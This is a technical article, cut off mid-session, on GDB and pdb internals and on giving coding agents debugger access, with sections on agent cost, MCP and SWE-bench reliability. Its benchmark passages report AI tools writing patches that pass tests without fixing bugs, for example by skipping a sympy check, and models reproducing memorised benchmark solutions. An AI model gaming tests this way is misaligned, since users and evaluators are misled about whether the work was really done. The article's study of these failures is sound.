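# Interactive debuggers and their use by AI agents: from GDB, pdb and IDE debuggers to debugger access for coding agents

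## What a debugger does and what a coding agent is

An interactive debugger is a program that runs another program, or attaches to one already running, and lets a user pause it, inspect its variables and step through it line by line. GDB does this mainly for compiled languages such as C and C++, and pdb does it for Python. Most integrated development environments (IDEs, editors with built-in tools for writing and running code) also include a debugger. Programmers have used debuggers for decades, and researchers have more recently started giving them to coding agents, which are language models that run commands and edit files on their own. Whether an agent gains much from a debugger depends on what it shows that simpler methods miss, and on how much effort it takes to use.

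A small Python program with a wrong result is enough to show the first part.

```python
 1  def trimmed_mean(scores):
 2      scores.remove(min(scores))
 3      return sum(scores) / len(scores)
 4
 5  def report(scores):
 6      mean = trimmed_mean(scores)
 7      return f"{len(scores)} judges, mean {mean}"
 8
 9  panel = [4, 8, 9]
10  print(report(panel))
```

The program takes the judges' scores, drops the lowest and averages the rest. There are three judges, so it should print "3 judges, mean 8.5", but it prints "2 judges, mean 8.5".

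Reading the code may be enough to find the fault. Someone who knows Python well will notice that `remove` on line 2 alters the list, and that Python passes a function the caller's list rather than a copy. Line 7 therefore counts one judge too few. The fault is easy to miss, though, because it is in `trimmed_mean`, which returns the correct mean, while the wrong number comes from `report`.

The program runs to the end, so there is no error message to read. If it called `report(panel)` three times, the third call would crash, because every call removes another score from the list. Python would then print a traceback, which lists the calls in progress when the error occurred and ends with "ZeroDivisionError: division by zero", in this case on line 3. That helps, but the bug is on line 2, which removed one score per call until the list was empty.

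Print debugging means adding statements that print values, rerunning the program and reading the output. A programmer might first print `mean`, which gives 8.5 but doesn't show the cause of the error. They might then print `scores` before and after line 6, which gives `[4, 8, 9]` and then `[8, 9]`, so the list loses its 4 inside the call. Each print shows only what the programmer chose to check before the run, and checking anything else requires another edit and another run.

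The programmer sets a breakpoint on line 6, which marks where execution should pause, and runs the program in a debugger. (GDB normally implements a breakpoint by overwriting a machine instruction, while pdb uses a hook in the Python interpreter.) Execution stops just before line 6, and the programmer can then examine the program state, which includes the values of variables, the contents of memory and the current position of execution. The state also includes the call stack, which holds a frame for each function call in progress. A frame records the call's arguments and local variables. Here the stack has two frames, one for the top-level code and one for `report`.

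Stepping runs a paused program one line at a time. Stepping *into* line 6 follows the call and adds a third frame, for `trimmed_mean`, where `scores` is `[4, 8, 9]`. Stepping *over* line 2 runs that line without going inside `min` or `remove`, and `scores` becomes `[8, 9]`. The programmer then moves up one frame, to `report`, and finds that `scores` is also `[8, 9]` there, which is the bug. Stepping *out* would finish the current call and pause again in its caller. For the version that crashes, a conditional breakpoint on line 2 that pauses only when `len(scores) == 1` would skip the first two calls and stop at the start of the third.

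In a ten-line program, two print statements work nearly as well as a debugger. A debugger is more useful when a program takes a long time to reach the fault, or when it isn't yet clear what to print.

### Finding the cause and passing the tests

Bug localisation is finding the place in the source code that causes a failure, here line 2. Program repair is changing the code so that the failure disappears and nothing else breaks. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Benchmarks and Solutions in Software Engineering*, define repair as a mapping from a faulty program, a specification and constraints (time, resources, code quality) to a program that satisfies the specification. This definition does not include the cause of the bug. In practice the specification is usually a test suite, so a repair can satisfy it and still be wrong if the tests are incomplete.

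Suppose the only test checks that `report([4, 8, 9])` returns "3 judges, mean 8.5". A good repair makes `trimmed_mean` average a new list, `sorted(scores)[1:]`, and leaves the original unchanged. A bad repair changes line 7 to print `len(scores) + 1`. Both pass the test, but under the bad repair the panel still loses a score with every call, so a second report on the same panel gives "2 judges, mean 9.0". In the research literature, as *ComPass* (2026) sets out, a patch that passes the tests is called *plausible*. A plausible patch is *correct* if it behaves like the developer's intended fix, and *overfitting* otherwise.

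Real agents write patches like the bad one. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a bug in sympy, a Python library for algebra. Creating a point with automatic evaluation switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates, even when the coordinates were integers. This happened because `im`, the function for the imaginary part of a number, always returned something Python counts as true in that mode. The sympy developers changed the check to test explicitly whether the imaginary part was zero. The tool CodeStory instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. The error went away and the tests passed, but in that mode the library would now accept a point with imaginary coordinates.

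Wang and colleagues examined the plausible patches of three such tools. When they ran all of the developers' tests, not just the test files the benchmark uses, 7.8% of the patches failed. With extra tests written by a language model, 29.6% behaved differently from the developers' fix. Since a patch can behave differently and still be correct, they checked 77 of these by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. They estimate that wrong patches inflated the tools' scores by a little over six percentage points. These were tools of the GPT-4o generation, and the rate for current models may well differ.

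*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of faulty repairs by language models, concludes that identifying the root cause and turning it into a suitable fix is harder than editing the code. This is the basic argument for giving an agent a debugger, since debuggers are for finding causes. However, a test suite that accepts `len(scores) + 1` gives the same score to an agent that understood the bug and one that didn't, so the score may miss some of the benefit if a debugger improves understanding.

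### The agent loop and the price of a step

An agent is a language model working in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The program around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call. If it is a tool call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

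A tool call is only structured text. To run the example above, a model might produce this:

```json
{"name": "shell", "arguments": {"command": ["python", "report.py"]}}
```

The surrounding program reads this, starts Python and returns the text "2 judges, mean 8.5" to the model. Researchers call everything around the model (code, prompts, tools, limits) the scaffold, though Bolin calls it the "harness". The scaffold matters a good deal. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a comparison in which the cost of a finished feature varied about 2.5-fold across harnesses with the same model. A scaffold can also include a subagent, a second agent with its own prompt and tools that takes over part of the work.

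An agent with a shell can already do print debugging. It can also write an execution probe, a short script that, for example, calls `report` and prints what happens to the list. Direct debugger access adds the debugger's ordinary commands to the agent's tools, but each command takes a separate call.

Models read and write text as tokens, numbers that each stand for a fragment of text, and providers generally charge by the token. In a loop like Codex's, the scaffold resends the whole conversation with every call. If the first prompt has *P* tokens and each call adds *d* more, then *n* calls use *nP* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 input tokens in total. With the invented but plausible values *P* = 10,000 and *d* = 500, twenty calls use 295,000 input tokens and sixty calls use 1,485,000, about five times as many.

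Prompt caching reduces this problem. Each prompt begins with the whole of the previous one, so the provider can reuse earlier computation. Bolin explains that the model's work then grows linearly with the length of the conversation instead of quadratically. *FlowPlan* (2026) points out that caching cuts the price but not the number of tokens processed. The tokens also take up room in the context window, the most a model can handle in one call. The cache works only if the beginning of the prompt stays identical. Changing the list of tools mid-conversation breaks it, so a scaffold that adds the debugger only when the agent gets stuck costs more to run at that moment.

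*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight models that each attempted 500 bug-fixing tasks four times in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code, and input tokens were the main cost, even with caching. A model's most expensive run on a task typically cost twice as much as its cheapest. Accuracy was highest at intermediate cost, and in the expensive runs the agents repeatedly reopened and re-edited the same files.

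The debugging session above uses seven commands: set a breakpoint, run, step into, step over, print, move up a frame, and print again. A person can type them in a few seconds. An agent with direct debugger access needs up to seven model calls, each including the full conversation, while a single probe that prints the list before and after could do the same job in one call. Shortening the output does not always reduce the cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* also cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool output raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to recover the missing information.

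### The Model Context Protocol

A debugger for agents also has to connect to scaffolds that other people have built, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* defines MCP as an open standard for how language models communicate with external systems. Since December 2025 it has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), a body under the Linux Foundation.

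The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes a host, which is the AI application (such as Claude Code or the editor Visual Studio Code), and servers, which are programs that offer tools. The host opens one client connection per server. A `tools/list` request returns each tool's name, description and input schema, which the host passes to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the arguments. A debugger offered through one such server can work with any host that supports the protocol.

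Debuggers fit the current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) a little awkwardly. A paused program has to stay paused between calls, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) project removed protocol-level sessions in its July 28 release, so each request now stands alone. A server that needs to remember something must issue a handle, a label such as "debug-1", which the model passes back with every later command. The maintainers say this works better than hidden session state because the model can see the handle. Codex's sandbox, which restricts what commands can touch, covers only its own shell tool, and Bolin notes that MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Those limits matter more for a debugger than for a server that only fetches weather forecasts, because a debugger can usually evaluate any expression inside the program it controls.

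### SWE-bench and how to read its scores

Many experiments with agents and debuggers report results on SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023 that contains 2,294 resolved GitHub issues from 12 open-source Python projects. For each issue, the agent gets the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a patch. The grader then runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some of them fail on the old code and should now pass, and others passed before and must still pass. The resolve rate is the share of tasks for which the agent's patch passes these tests.

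Two subsets of SWE-bench are used often. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks and exists mainly to make runs cheaper. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, which OpenAI selected in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and removed those with vague descriptions or unfair tests.

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores for its frontier models. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, many unfair tests remained in the benchmark. Engineers re-examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Second, the benchmark was contaminated, because the tasks and their solutions are public and had appeared in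 models' training data. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the developers' exact change.

Scores have kept climbing anyway. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports a score of 97.00% for the leading system on September 1, 2026. This is surprising given OpenAI's audit, which found flaws in about 82 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI considered those tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human, yet a system that fails only 15 tasks must have passed at least about 67 of them. Remembered solutions would explain that, though better guesses about unstated requirements probably account for some of it. When *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the tasks it identified as contaminated, the scores of the top ten submissions fell by up to 11.8%.

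OpenAI first recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its audit of the benchmark, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

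So a score on SWE-bench Verified or Lite is weak evidence of the limit of what agents can do. It is still useful for comparing two scaffolds around the same model, such as one with a debugger and one without, because unfair tests and remembered fixes affect both scaffolds alike. But tasks that both pass or both fail for these reasons dilute the comparison, which can make a helpful debugger look less helpful than it is. The same agent can also behave quite differently from one run to the next, so a gap of two points on Verified, which is ten tasks, may be luck unless the experimenters repeated their runs. Comparing models requires keeping the scaffold the same instead, and CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* does this by running every model in one plain, terminal-only scaffold.

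## GDB: stopping and inspecting a compiled program

Breakpoints are older than debuggers. Programmers set up calculations on ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, by plugging cables between units. They stopped a calculation at a chosen point by pulling out a cable, which they called a breakpoint, an idea that came from ENIAC programmer Betty Holberton. By the 1980s, Berkeley's version of Unix included a debugger called DBX. Richard Stallman wrote GDB largely in its spirit in 1986, as part of the GNU project to build a free operating system. GDB's developers released version 18.1 in September 2026. It works with C, C++, Rust, Go, Fortran and several other languages.

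A compiled program is harder to debug than a Python script. It runs as machine instructions in its own process, the operating system prevents other processes from accessing its memory, and the instructions contain no variable names or line numbers. GDB relies on the operating system, the processor and the compiler to overcome these obstacles.

### Taking control of another process

On Linux, the operating system supports debuggers through `ptrace`, a request that a program can make to the kernel (the core of the operating system). The Linux manual's *ptrace(2)* page describes how one process, the "tracer", can control another, the "tracee", and read and change its memory and registers. Registers are small storage slots inside the processor. One of them, the program counter, holds the address of the next instruction.

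When the user types `run`, GDB starts a child process, which asks the kernel to let its parent trace it and then loads the program to be debugged. The kernel pauses the new program before its first instruction. GDB can also attach to a process that is already running, such as a server that has stopped responding, if the kernel permits it.

After that, GDB mostly waits for signals, which are messages the kernel sends to a process when, for example, it tries to access memory it isn't allowed to use. A traced process stops whenever a signal arrives, even one it would normally ignore, and the kernel reports the reason to GDB. The exception is SIGKILL, which kills the process as usual. While the process is stopped, GDB can read its memory and registers, let it continue, or let it run exactly one instruction. When a program crashes under GDB, the signal reaches GDB first, so instead of ending,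 the program stays stopped at the instruction that caused the crash, with its memory intact.

### Breakpoints and watchpoints

A debugger could implement a breakpoint by running the program one instruction at a time and checking the program counter after each. NYU's *Class 22* (2025), a set of lecture notes on how GDB works, puts the cost at about a microsecond per step, which makes the program run as if on a 1 MHz processor. GDB edits the program instead. On an x86 processor, the kind in most PCs and servers, it works like this:

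1. GDB saves the byte at the chosen address and writes the value `0xCC` in its place. This is the instruction `int 3`, whose only purpose is to interrupt the program.
2. When the program reaches that byte, the processor hands control to the kernel, which sends the program a signal. The program stops and GDB takes over.
3. GDB compares the program counter with its list of breakpoints to work out which one the program hit.
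4. When the user continues, GDB puts the original byte back, moves the program counter back by one byte, runs that single instruction, writes `0xCC` again and lets the program go.

The trap has to be one byte long because x86 instructions vary from 1 to 15 bytes. A longer trap could overwrite part of the next instruction, which GDB's *Breakpoint Handling* calls a disaster if other code jumps there. Intel therefore provides a one-byte form of `int 3`, according to the Intel manual quoted in *How debuggers work part 2 breakpoints* (2011).

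While the original byte is back in place, another thread could run past the breakpoint. By default, GDB prevents this by stopping every thread whenever one stops. In "non-stop" mode, where the other threads keep running, GDB can instead execute a copy of the original instruction from a different address, leaving the trap in place.

Conditional breakpoints use the same trap. Stephen Kell explains in *Diverting trains of thought, wasting precious time* (2016) that the debugger takes the trap every time, evaluates the condition, and silently resumes the program if it is false. A condition inside a loop that runs millions of times can therefore slow a program down badly, even if it is true only once. The debugger evaluates conditions with a small interpreter for each language it supports, using the values of variables in the paused process. If an expression includes a function call, the debugger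 builds a frame on the program's own stack and runs the function there, so a `print` command can change the program's state.

A watchpoint pauses the program when a value changes, wherever in the code that happens. It is useful when a programmer knows which value is wrong but not which line made it wrong. x86 processors have four debug registers for watchpoints, each of which can cover 1, 2, 4 or 8 bytes of memory. The processor interrupts the program after any instruction that writes to that memory, so the program runs at full speed until then.

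Four registers of 8 bytes cover at most 32 bytes, and hardware breakpoints use the same registers. When they run out, GDB runs the program one instruction at a time and checks the value after each. This is hundreds of times slower than normal execution, according to GDB's *Set Watchpoints*, but it can still be useful when the programmer has no idea which part of the program is at fault. GDB deletes watchpoints on local variables when the function returns, so a programmer who restarts the program has to set them again.

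### From machine addresses to source code

All of this works on addresses, while the programmer thinks in lines and variables. To connect the two, the compiler adds debugging information to the executable file when given the option `-g`. On Linux, this information is in a format called DWARF.

The debugging information includes a table that pairs instruction addresses with source lines. When the user types `break 14`, GDB looks up line 14 and puts a trap at the first instruction of the statement there. Other entries record each variable's type and location. The location depends on the program counter, because a variable can be in a register for a few instructions and then in memory. Kell notes that a value can also be split between the two.

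GDB also uses these tables to print the call stack. In unoptimised x86 code, each frame contains the return address and a pointer to the caller's frame. GDB follows these pointers and looks up each return address to get a function name and line number. Compilers often leave the pointers out of optimised code, so DWARF has another table that describes how to find the caller from any instruction.

The `-g` option uses disk space but doesn't slow the program. According to the documentation of GCC, the GNU compiler, it has no effect on the generated code.

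### A session on a crashing program

This C program stores a name and a pointer to a mark for each of three judges, then adds up the marks. It should print "total 21".

```c
 1  #include <stdio.h>
 2  #include <string.h>
 3
 4  struct judge { char name[8]; int *score; };
 5  struct judge panel[3];
 6  int marks[] = {4, 8, 9};
 7
 8  void enter(int i, const char *name) {
 9      panel[i].score = &marks[i];
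10      strcpy(panel[i].name, name);
11  }
12
13  int points(const int *score) {
14      return *score;
15  }
16
17  int total(int n) {
18      int sum = 0;
19      for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
20          sum += points(panel[i].score);
21      return sum;
22  }
23
24  int main(void) {
25      enter(0, "Ito");
26      enter(1, "Wojciechowska");
27      enter(2, "Diaz");
28      printf("total %d\n", total(3));
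29  }
```

Instead it prints "Segmentation fault (core dumped)", without the line number that a Python traceback would give. The programmer compiles the file with `gcc -g -O0 panel.c -o panel`, where `-O0` turns off optimisation, and opens the result with `gdb ./panel`. GDB's replies below are shortened, and the addresses would differ slightly between machines.

```
(gdb) run
Program received signal SIGSEGV, Segmentation fault.
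points (score=0x616b73776f) at panel.c:14
14          return *score;
(gdb) backtrace
#0  points (score=0x616b73776f) at panel.c:14
#1  total (n=3) at panel.c:20
#2  main () at panel.c:28
```

After `run`, GDB reports the signal, the function, its argument and the line where the program stopped. Line 14 correctly reads the number that a pointer leads to, but the pointer is bad, so the programmer has to find out where it came from. `backtrace` lists the calls still in progress, innermost first, and frame 1 is the one that passed the pointer in. The list omits `enter`, which returned long before the crash, so it is easy to mistake a backtrace for a full history of the program's calls.

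```
(gdb) frame 1
#1  total (n=3) at panel.c:20
20              sum += points(panel[i].score);
(gdb) print i
$1 = 1
(gdb) print panel[1]
$2 = {name = "Wojciech", score = 0x616b73776f}
```

`frame 1` selects the caller, `total`, and `print` then uses that function's variables. The crash happened at the second judge, whose pointer is already wrong in the `panel` array. A sharp programmer will notice that the judge's name stops after eight letters and may guess the cause. One who doesn't still knows that some line wrote a bad value into `panel[1].score`. Only line 9 assigns to that field, and it looks correct, so they set a watchpoint and run the program again.

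```
(gdb) watch panel[1].score
Hardware watchpoint 1: panel[1].score
(gdb) run
Old value = (int *) 0x0
New value = (int *) 0x555555558014 <marks+4>
enter (i=1, name=0x555555556008 "Wojciechowska") at panel.c:10
(gdb) continue
Old value = (int *) 0x555555558014 <marks+4>
New value = (int *) 0x616b73776f
```

GDB prompts for confirmation before restarting because a restart discards the crashed process and everything in it. The watchpoint survives because `panel` is a global variable. The first pause is harmless because line 9 has just stored the address of the second mark, so the program can continue. At the second pause, the bad address has replaced the good one. The program is now inside `strcpy`, the library function that copies text, and `up` moves to the frame that called it, `enter` at line 10.

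The bug is that the `name` field has room for eight characters, but "Wojciechowska" needs thirteen plus a zero byte that marks the end. `strcpy` doesn't check the length, so it wrote the remaining letters over the pointer next to the field. The fix is to check the length or make the field bigger, and the code that needs to change doesn't appear in the original backtrace.

The session took nine commands. GDB supplied information at each pause, but the programmer chose what to inspect next and had to recognise that only the second write was wrong.

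### Optimised code

The session relied on `-O0`, which turns optimisation off so that the compiler translates each line more or less literally. When optimisation is on, the compiler rearranges the program to make it faster, and the debugger shows the rearranged code, or "what is really there", as GDB's *Optimized Code* puts it.

In `panel.c`, the compiler would probably copy the body of `points` into `total` to save a call. GDB can still display a frame for `points`, but must reconstruct it from the DWARF information. The variable `i` could disappear, since the loop can advance a pointer through the array without counting, and `print i` might then return `<optimized out>`. According to its documentation, GCC can eliminate loop variables at `-O2` and `-O3`, and explicit temporary variables from `-O1` up. Compilers can sometimes record how to compute a missing variable from the values that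 remain, as FSFLA's *GCC gOlogy* describes. Stepping also becomes confusing because the compiler mixes instructions from different lines, so the current line jumps back and forth.

GDB sometimes doesn't print a value even when it has a candidate. In an example from AMD's copy of the manual, a function can call itself by a tail call, a jump that reuses the current frame. Such jumps leave no trace, so GDB can't determine whether the function has changed its argument since the start, and it prints `<optimized out>` rather than a number that might be wrong.

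The usual advice is to recompile without optimisation, but a bug that depends on timing or memory layout may not appear in the new build. `panel.c` is a mild example of how the two builds can behave differently. Ubuntu's compiler adds a length check to `strcpy` in optimised builds, so the optimised version would abort inside `enter` before reaching the crash in `points`.

### Core dumps

Most software that people use is optimised, and when it crashes there is usually no debugger attached. The words "core dumped" in the error message mean that the kernel saved a copy of the process's memory and registers to a file. The command `gdb panel core` opens that file together with the program `panel`, though by default many Linux systems put the file somewhere else or don't keep it.

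`backtrace`, `frame` and `print` work on a core dump as they did in the session, but stepping and continuing don't, because there is no process left to run. In `panel.c`, the programmer can find the bad pointer but can't watch the write that produced it, so they have to work backwards from what is in memory. Here that is enough. The command `x/s panel[1].name` prints memory as text up to the next zero byte, and returns "Wojciechowska", including the five letters stored in the pointer. Often what remains in memory is less helpful.

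### Running backwards and replaying

Restarting the program was safe in the session because `panel.c` fails the same way every time, so a programmer who continues once too often can start again. If a program takes an hour to fail, that mistake can mean waiting another hour.

GDB has supported reverse execution since version 7.0, released in September 2009. GDB's *Reverse Execution* describes the process as "un-executing" instructions, most recent first, and restoring the memory and registers that each one changed. The commands `reverse-step`, `reverse-next` and `reverse-continue` mirror the ordinary ones, and breakpoints and watchpoints work in reverse too. With a recording of `panel.c`, the programmer could set the watchpoint at the moment of the crash, run `reverse-continue`, and reach the write inside `strcpy` without restarting or passing the harmless write first.

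To run a program backward on an ordinary Linux machine, the programmer has to type `record` before the fault happens, and GDB then logs the effects of every instruction. This is slow and uses a lot of memory, so by default GDB keeps a limited number of instructions. When it reaches the limit, it stops and asks whether to halt or to continue and discard the oldest entries. In practice, the programmer needs to know roughly where the problem is, so they can set breakpoints before and after it and record only the part in between. Reverse execution also can't undo text the program has already printed or messages it has sent over a network.

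Mozilla's developers built a separate tool, rr, to catch intermittent test failures in Firefox. It records much less, because most instructions give the same result every time if they start from the same registers and memory. rr logs the results of requests to the kernel, the signals, and the moments when execution switched between threads. To reproduce those moments exactly, it runs only one thread at a time and uses a counter in the processor as a clock. The user types `rr record ./panel` to make a recording and `rr replay` to open it in GDB. To go backwards, rr restores an earlier snapshot and runs forwards to the point the user asked for.

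Record and replay helps most with bugs that are hard to reproduce. For example, two threads might corrupt a value only when they reach the same line in an unlucky order, about once in 500 runs. Restarting the program under GDB will almost certainly produce a run that works, and a breakpoint makes things worse because pausing changes the timing. With rr, the programmer can run the test in a loop until one recording contains the failure. Every replay of that recording then fails in the same way, with the same values at the same addresses, so the programmer can find a bad address in one replay and set a watchpoint on it in the next, even days later.

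Because rr runs threads one at a time, programs that depend on many threads running at once become much slower, and some bugs never appear. rr has a mode that varies the switching between threads to provoke more of these bugs. It also needs processor counters that many virtual machines and containers don't make available. Coding agents usually run in such environments, so rr may be unavailable to them.

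### Driving GDB from another program

A person doesn't have to be the one typing. In its simplest form, GDB accepts a list of commands in advance:

```
gdb -batch -ex run -ex "backtrace full" ./panel
```

This runs the program until it crashes, prints every frame with its local variables, and exits. An agent with a shell can do this in one tool call, without a special debugger tool. The output includes the bad pointer and the value of `i`, but not the cause.

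GDB also contains a Python interpreter, with functions for reading variables, walking the stack, setting breakpoints and reacting to events. A script can make decisions that would otherwise need a person at the prompt. This one repeats the watchpoint search from the session:

```python
import gdb

class Writer(gdb.Breakpoint):
    def stop(self):
        gdb.execute("backtrace 2")
        return False          # carry on without pausing

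Writer("panel[1].score", gdb.BP_WATCHPOINT)
gdb.execute("run")
gdb.execute("backtrace")
```

GDB calls the `stop` method each time the watched value changes. The method prints the two innermost frames and returns `False`, so the program continues. The output contains three backtraces, for the harmless write, the write inside `strcpy`, and the crash. An agent can run the script in one tool call, while the session's commands take up to nine. But whoever writes the script must already suspect `panel[1].score`, which the programmer discovered only halfway through the session. Print debugging has the same weakness, and it also requires editing the source code.

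Programs that want to hold a conversation with GDB, and keep the process paused between requests, can use its machine interface, GDB/MI. Many graphical front ends use it. The commands have fixed names, such as `-break-insert` and `-exec-run`, and the replies consist of labelled fields. The crash in `panel.c` looks like this, again shortened:

```
*stopped,reason="signal-received",signal-name="SIGSEGV",
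 frame={func="points",args=[{name="score",value="0x616b73776f"}],
 file="panel.c",line="14"}
```

A program can pick out the function and line from this without parsing sentences meant for people. GDB also supports the Debugger Adapter Protocol, a newer alternative that many editors share. According to the GDB home page, version 18 adds a Python class for core dumps and lets a Debugger Adapter Protocol client open a core dump. Systems in which a language model controls GDB can therefore use these interfaces instead of imitating a person typing commands. Examples include ChatDBG, which answers a developer's questions, and DebugHarness, whose agents work on C and C++ programs.

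## pdb: a debugger inside the Python interpreter

pdb is the debugger in Python's standard library. The command `python -m pdb report.py` runs a script under it, and a call to the built-in function `breakpoint()` starts it in the middle of a program. GDB controls a separate process from outside, but pdb is a Python module that runs inside the program it debugs. It doesn't need `ptrace`, trap instructions or DWARF tables, because the Python interpreter can call the debugger as it runs each line.

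### How pdb pauses a program

A program can register a trace function with `sys.settrace`, and the interpreter calls that function when certain events occur. The Python documentation's *sys* page lists "call" (the program enters a function), "line" (it is about to run a new line), "return" and "exception", plus an event for each interpreter instruction, which is off by default. The trace function receives the current frame, so it can read the line number and the local variables.

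A few lines are enough to show this. They replace lines 9 and 10 of the judges' scores program:

```python
import sys

def tracer(frame, event, arg):
    if event == "line" and frame.f_code.co_name == "trimmed_mean":
        print(frame.f_lineno, frame.f_locals["scores"])
    return tracer

sys.settrace(tracer)
report([4, 8, 9])
```

The output is `2 [4, 8, 9]` and then `3 [8, 9]`. A line event comes just before the line runs, so line 2 must have removed the 4. The call to `report` produces eight events (two calls, four lines and two returns), and the tracer ignores all but two of them.

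pdb builds on a module called `bdb`, which contains a more elaborate trace function. The Python documentation's *bdb* page describes two checks on each line event: whether the user's last stepping command should stop here, and whether there is an active breakpoint on this line. If either is true, `bdb` calls a method that pdb supplies. pdb's version prints the current line, shows a prompt and waits for a command. The program pauses simply because the interpreter is waiting for that method to return. Other threads can keep running in the meantime, while GDB stops them by default.

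The stepping commands only change when the debugger stops next. `step` stops at the next traced event, including one inside a called function. `next` stops at the next line of the current function, or in its caller if the function returns. `continue` stops only at breakpoints, and if there are none, `bdb` removes the trace function and the program runs at full speed. If a breakpoint's condition raises an error, `bdb` pauses anyway, so a misspelt variable name in the condition makes the breakpoint unconditional.

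Running inside the interpreter has drawbacks too. Built-in functions such as `min` are compiled C code and produce no line events, so pdb can't step into them. If C code crashes the process, pdb crashes with it, and the programmer needs GDB.

### Why tracing is slow, and what sys.monitoring changed

GDB's trap doesn't slow the program until the program reaches it, but a trace function slows every line, because the interpreter has to call a Python function that runs many instructions even when it doesn't need to stop. `bdb` avoids some of this by not tracing lines in files without breakpoints, unless the user is stepping through them, but it still receives an event for every call. Shannon (2021) wrote in *PEP 669*, one of the proposals Python's developers use to agree on changes, that tenfold slowdowns under a debugger or profiler were common.

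The proposal led to `sys.monitoring`, which arrived in Python 3.12. Python runs a program as bytecode, a series of simple instructions for the interpreter. When a debugger turns on an event, the interpreter replaces only the relevant instructions with versions that also call the debugger. GDB does something similar when it writes its trap byte into machine code.

To set a breakpoint, the debugger turns on line events for one function. Its callback returns `DISABLE` for every line without a breakpoint, and the interpreter then stops reporting that line. If a ten-line loop runs a million times and the breakpoint is on the line after it, a trace function would run about ten million times. With `sys.monitoring`, the callback runs only once for each line. According to the Python documentation's *sys.monitoring* page, a program can run under a debugger with no overhead if only a few breakpoints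 remain active.

Shannon expected little improvement for tools that need every line event, because most of the time is spent in the callbacks. A conditional breakpoint inside the loop would also stay slow, as it does in GDB.

pdb itself adopted `sys.monitoring` only in Python 3.14. According to the Python documentation's *pdb* page, `breakpoint()` now always uses it, while a program that builds its own debugger from the `Pdb` class gets `sys.settrace` unless it chooses otherwise. Older projects don't benefit. The tasks in SWE-bench come from 2023 or earlier, so an agent debugging them will most likely be running a version of Python that has only the slow mechanism.

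### A pdb session

Here is the original `report.py` under pdb, with file paths shortened. pdb first pauses before line 1.

```
$ python -m pdb report.py
> report.py(1)<module>()
-> def trimmed_mean(scores):
(Pdb) break 6
Breakpoint 1 at report.py:6
(Pdb) continue
> report.py(6)report()
-> mean = trimmed_mean(scores)
(Pdb) p scores
[4, 8, 9]
(Pdb) step
--Call--
> report.py(1)trimmed_mean()
-> def trimmed_mean(scores):
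(Pdb) next
> report.py(2)trimmed_mean()
-> scores.remove(min(scores))
(Pdb) next
> report.py(3)trimmed_mean()
-> return sum(scores) / len(scores)
(Pdb) p scores
[8, 9]
(Pdb) up
> report.py(6)report()
-> mean = trimmed_mean(scores)
(Pdb) p scores
[8, 9]
```

`p` is pdb's print command. The last two commands show that `report` has lost a score as well, so the two functions share one list.

The nine commands return fifteen lines. `break` and each `p` return one line, `continue`, `up` and each `next` return two, and `step` returns three because it stops at the call before reaching the function's first line. Only the three lines from `p` contain values, and the rest mostly repeat source code that the programmer can already see in an editor.

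pdb can also print a value automatically with `display`, but the obvious use of it fails here. `display scores` prints the list again only if it has changed since the last pause, and pdb checks this by comparing the list with the earlier value. `remove` alters the list in place, so the "earlier value" is the same object and always matches. `display scores[:]` makes a copy each time and works, printing the new list next to the old one. A programmer who doesn't know this could conclude from pdb's silence that line 2 left the list alone, which is the exact misunderstanding that caused the bug.

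### After an uncaught exception

The version of the program that crashes, `crash.py`, has `print(report(panel))` on lines 10, 11 and 12. When a Python program fails with an uncaught exception, the exception object keeps references to the frames that were active, so their variables survive. pdb can open those frames afterwards, which Python calls post-mortem debugging. With `python -m pdb` this happens automatically:

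```
$ python -m pdb crash.py
(Pdb) continue
2 judges, mean 8.5
1 judges, mean 9.0
ZeroDivisionError: division by zero
Uncaught exception. Entering post mortem debugging
> crash.py(3)trimmed_mean()
-> return sum(scores) / len(scores)
(Pdb) p scores
[]
(Pdb) up 2
> crash.py(12)<module>()
-> print(report(panel))
(Pdb) p panel
[]
```

Three commands after the crash, the programmer knows that the list was empty and that `panel`, which line 9 set to three scores, is empty too. They didn't need to choose a breakpoint or guess where the program would fail. As with a core dump, they can inspect the program but can't step through it, and the frames of the first two calls are gone.

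In an interactive Python session, `pdb.pm()` opens the most recent uncaught exception in the same way. If a program caught one exception and raised another in its place, the `exceptions` command, new in Python 3.13, lists the chained exceptions and can switch between them. This helps because the original error is often more informative than the one that stopped the program.

When the user leaves post-mortem mode with `continue`, pdb restarts the program and keeps the breakpoints. A programmer who wants to see the removal that emptied the list can therefore now set the conditional breakpoint from the first section, which skips the first two calls:

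```
(Pdb) break 2, len(scores) == 1
Breakpoint 1 at crash.py:2
(Pdb) continue
> crash.py(1)<module>()
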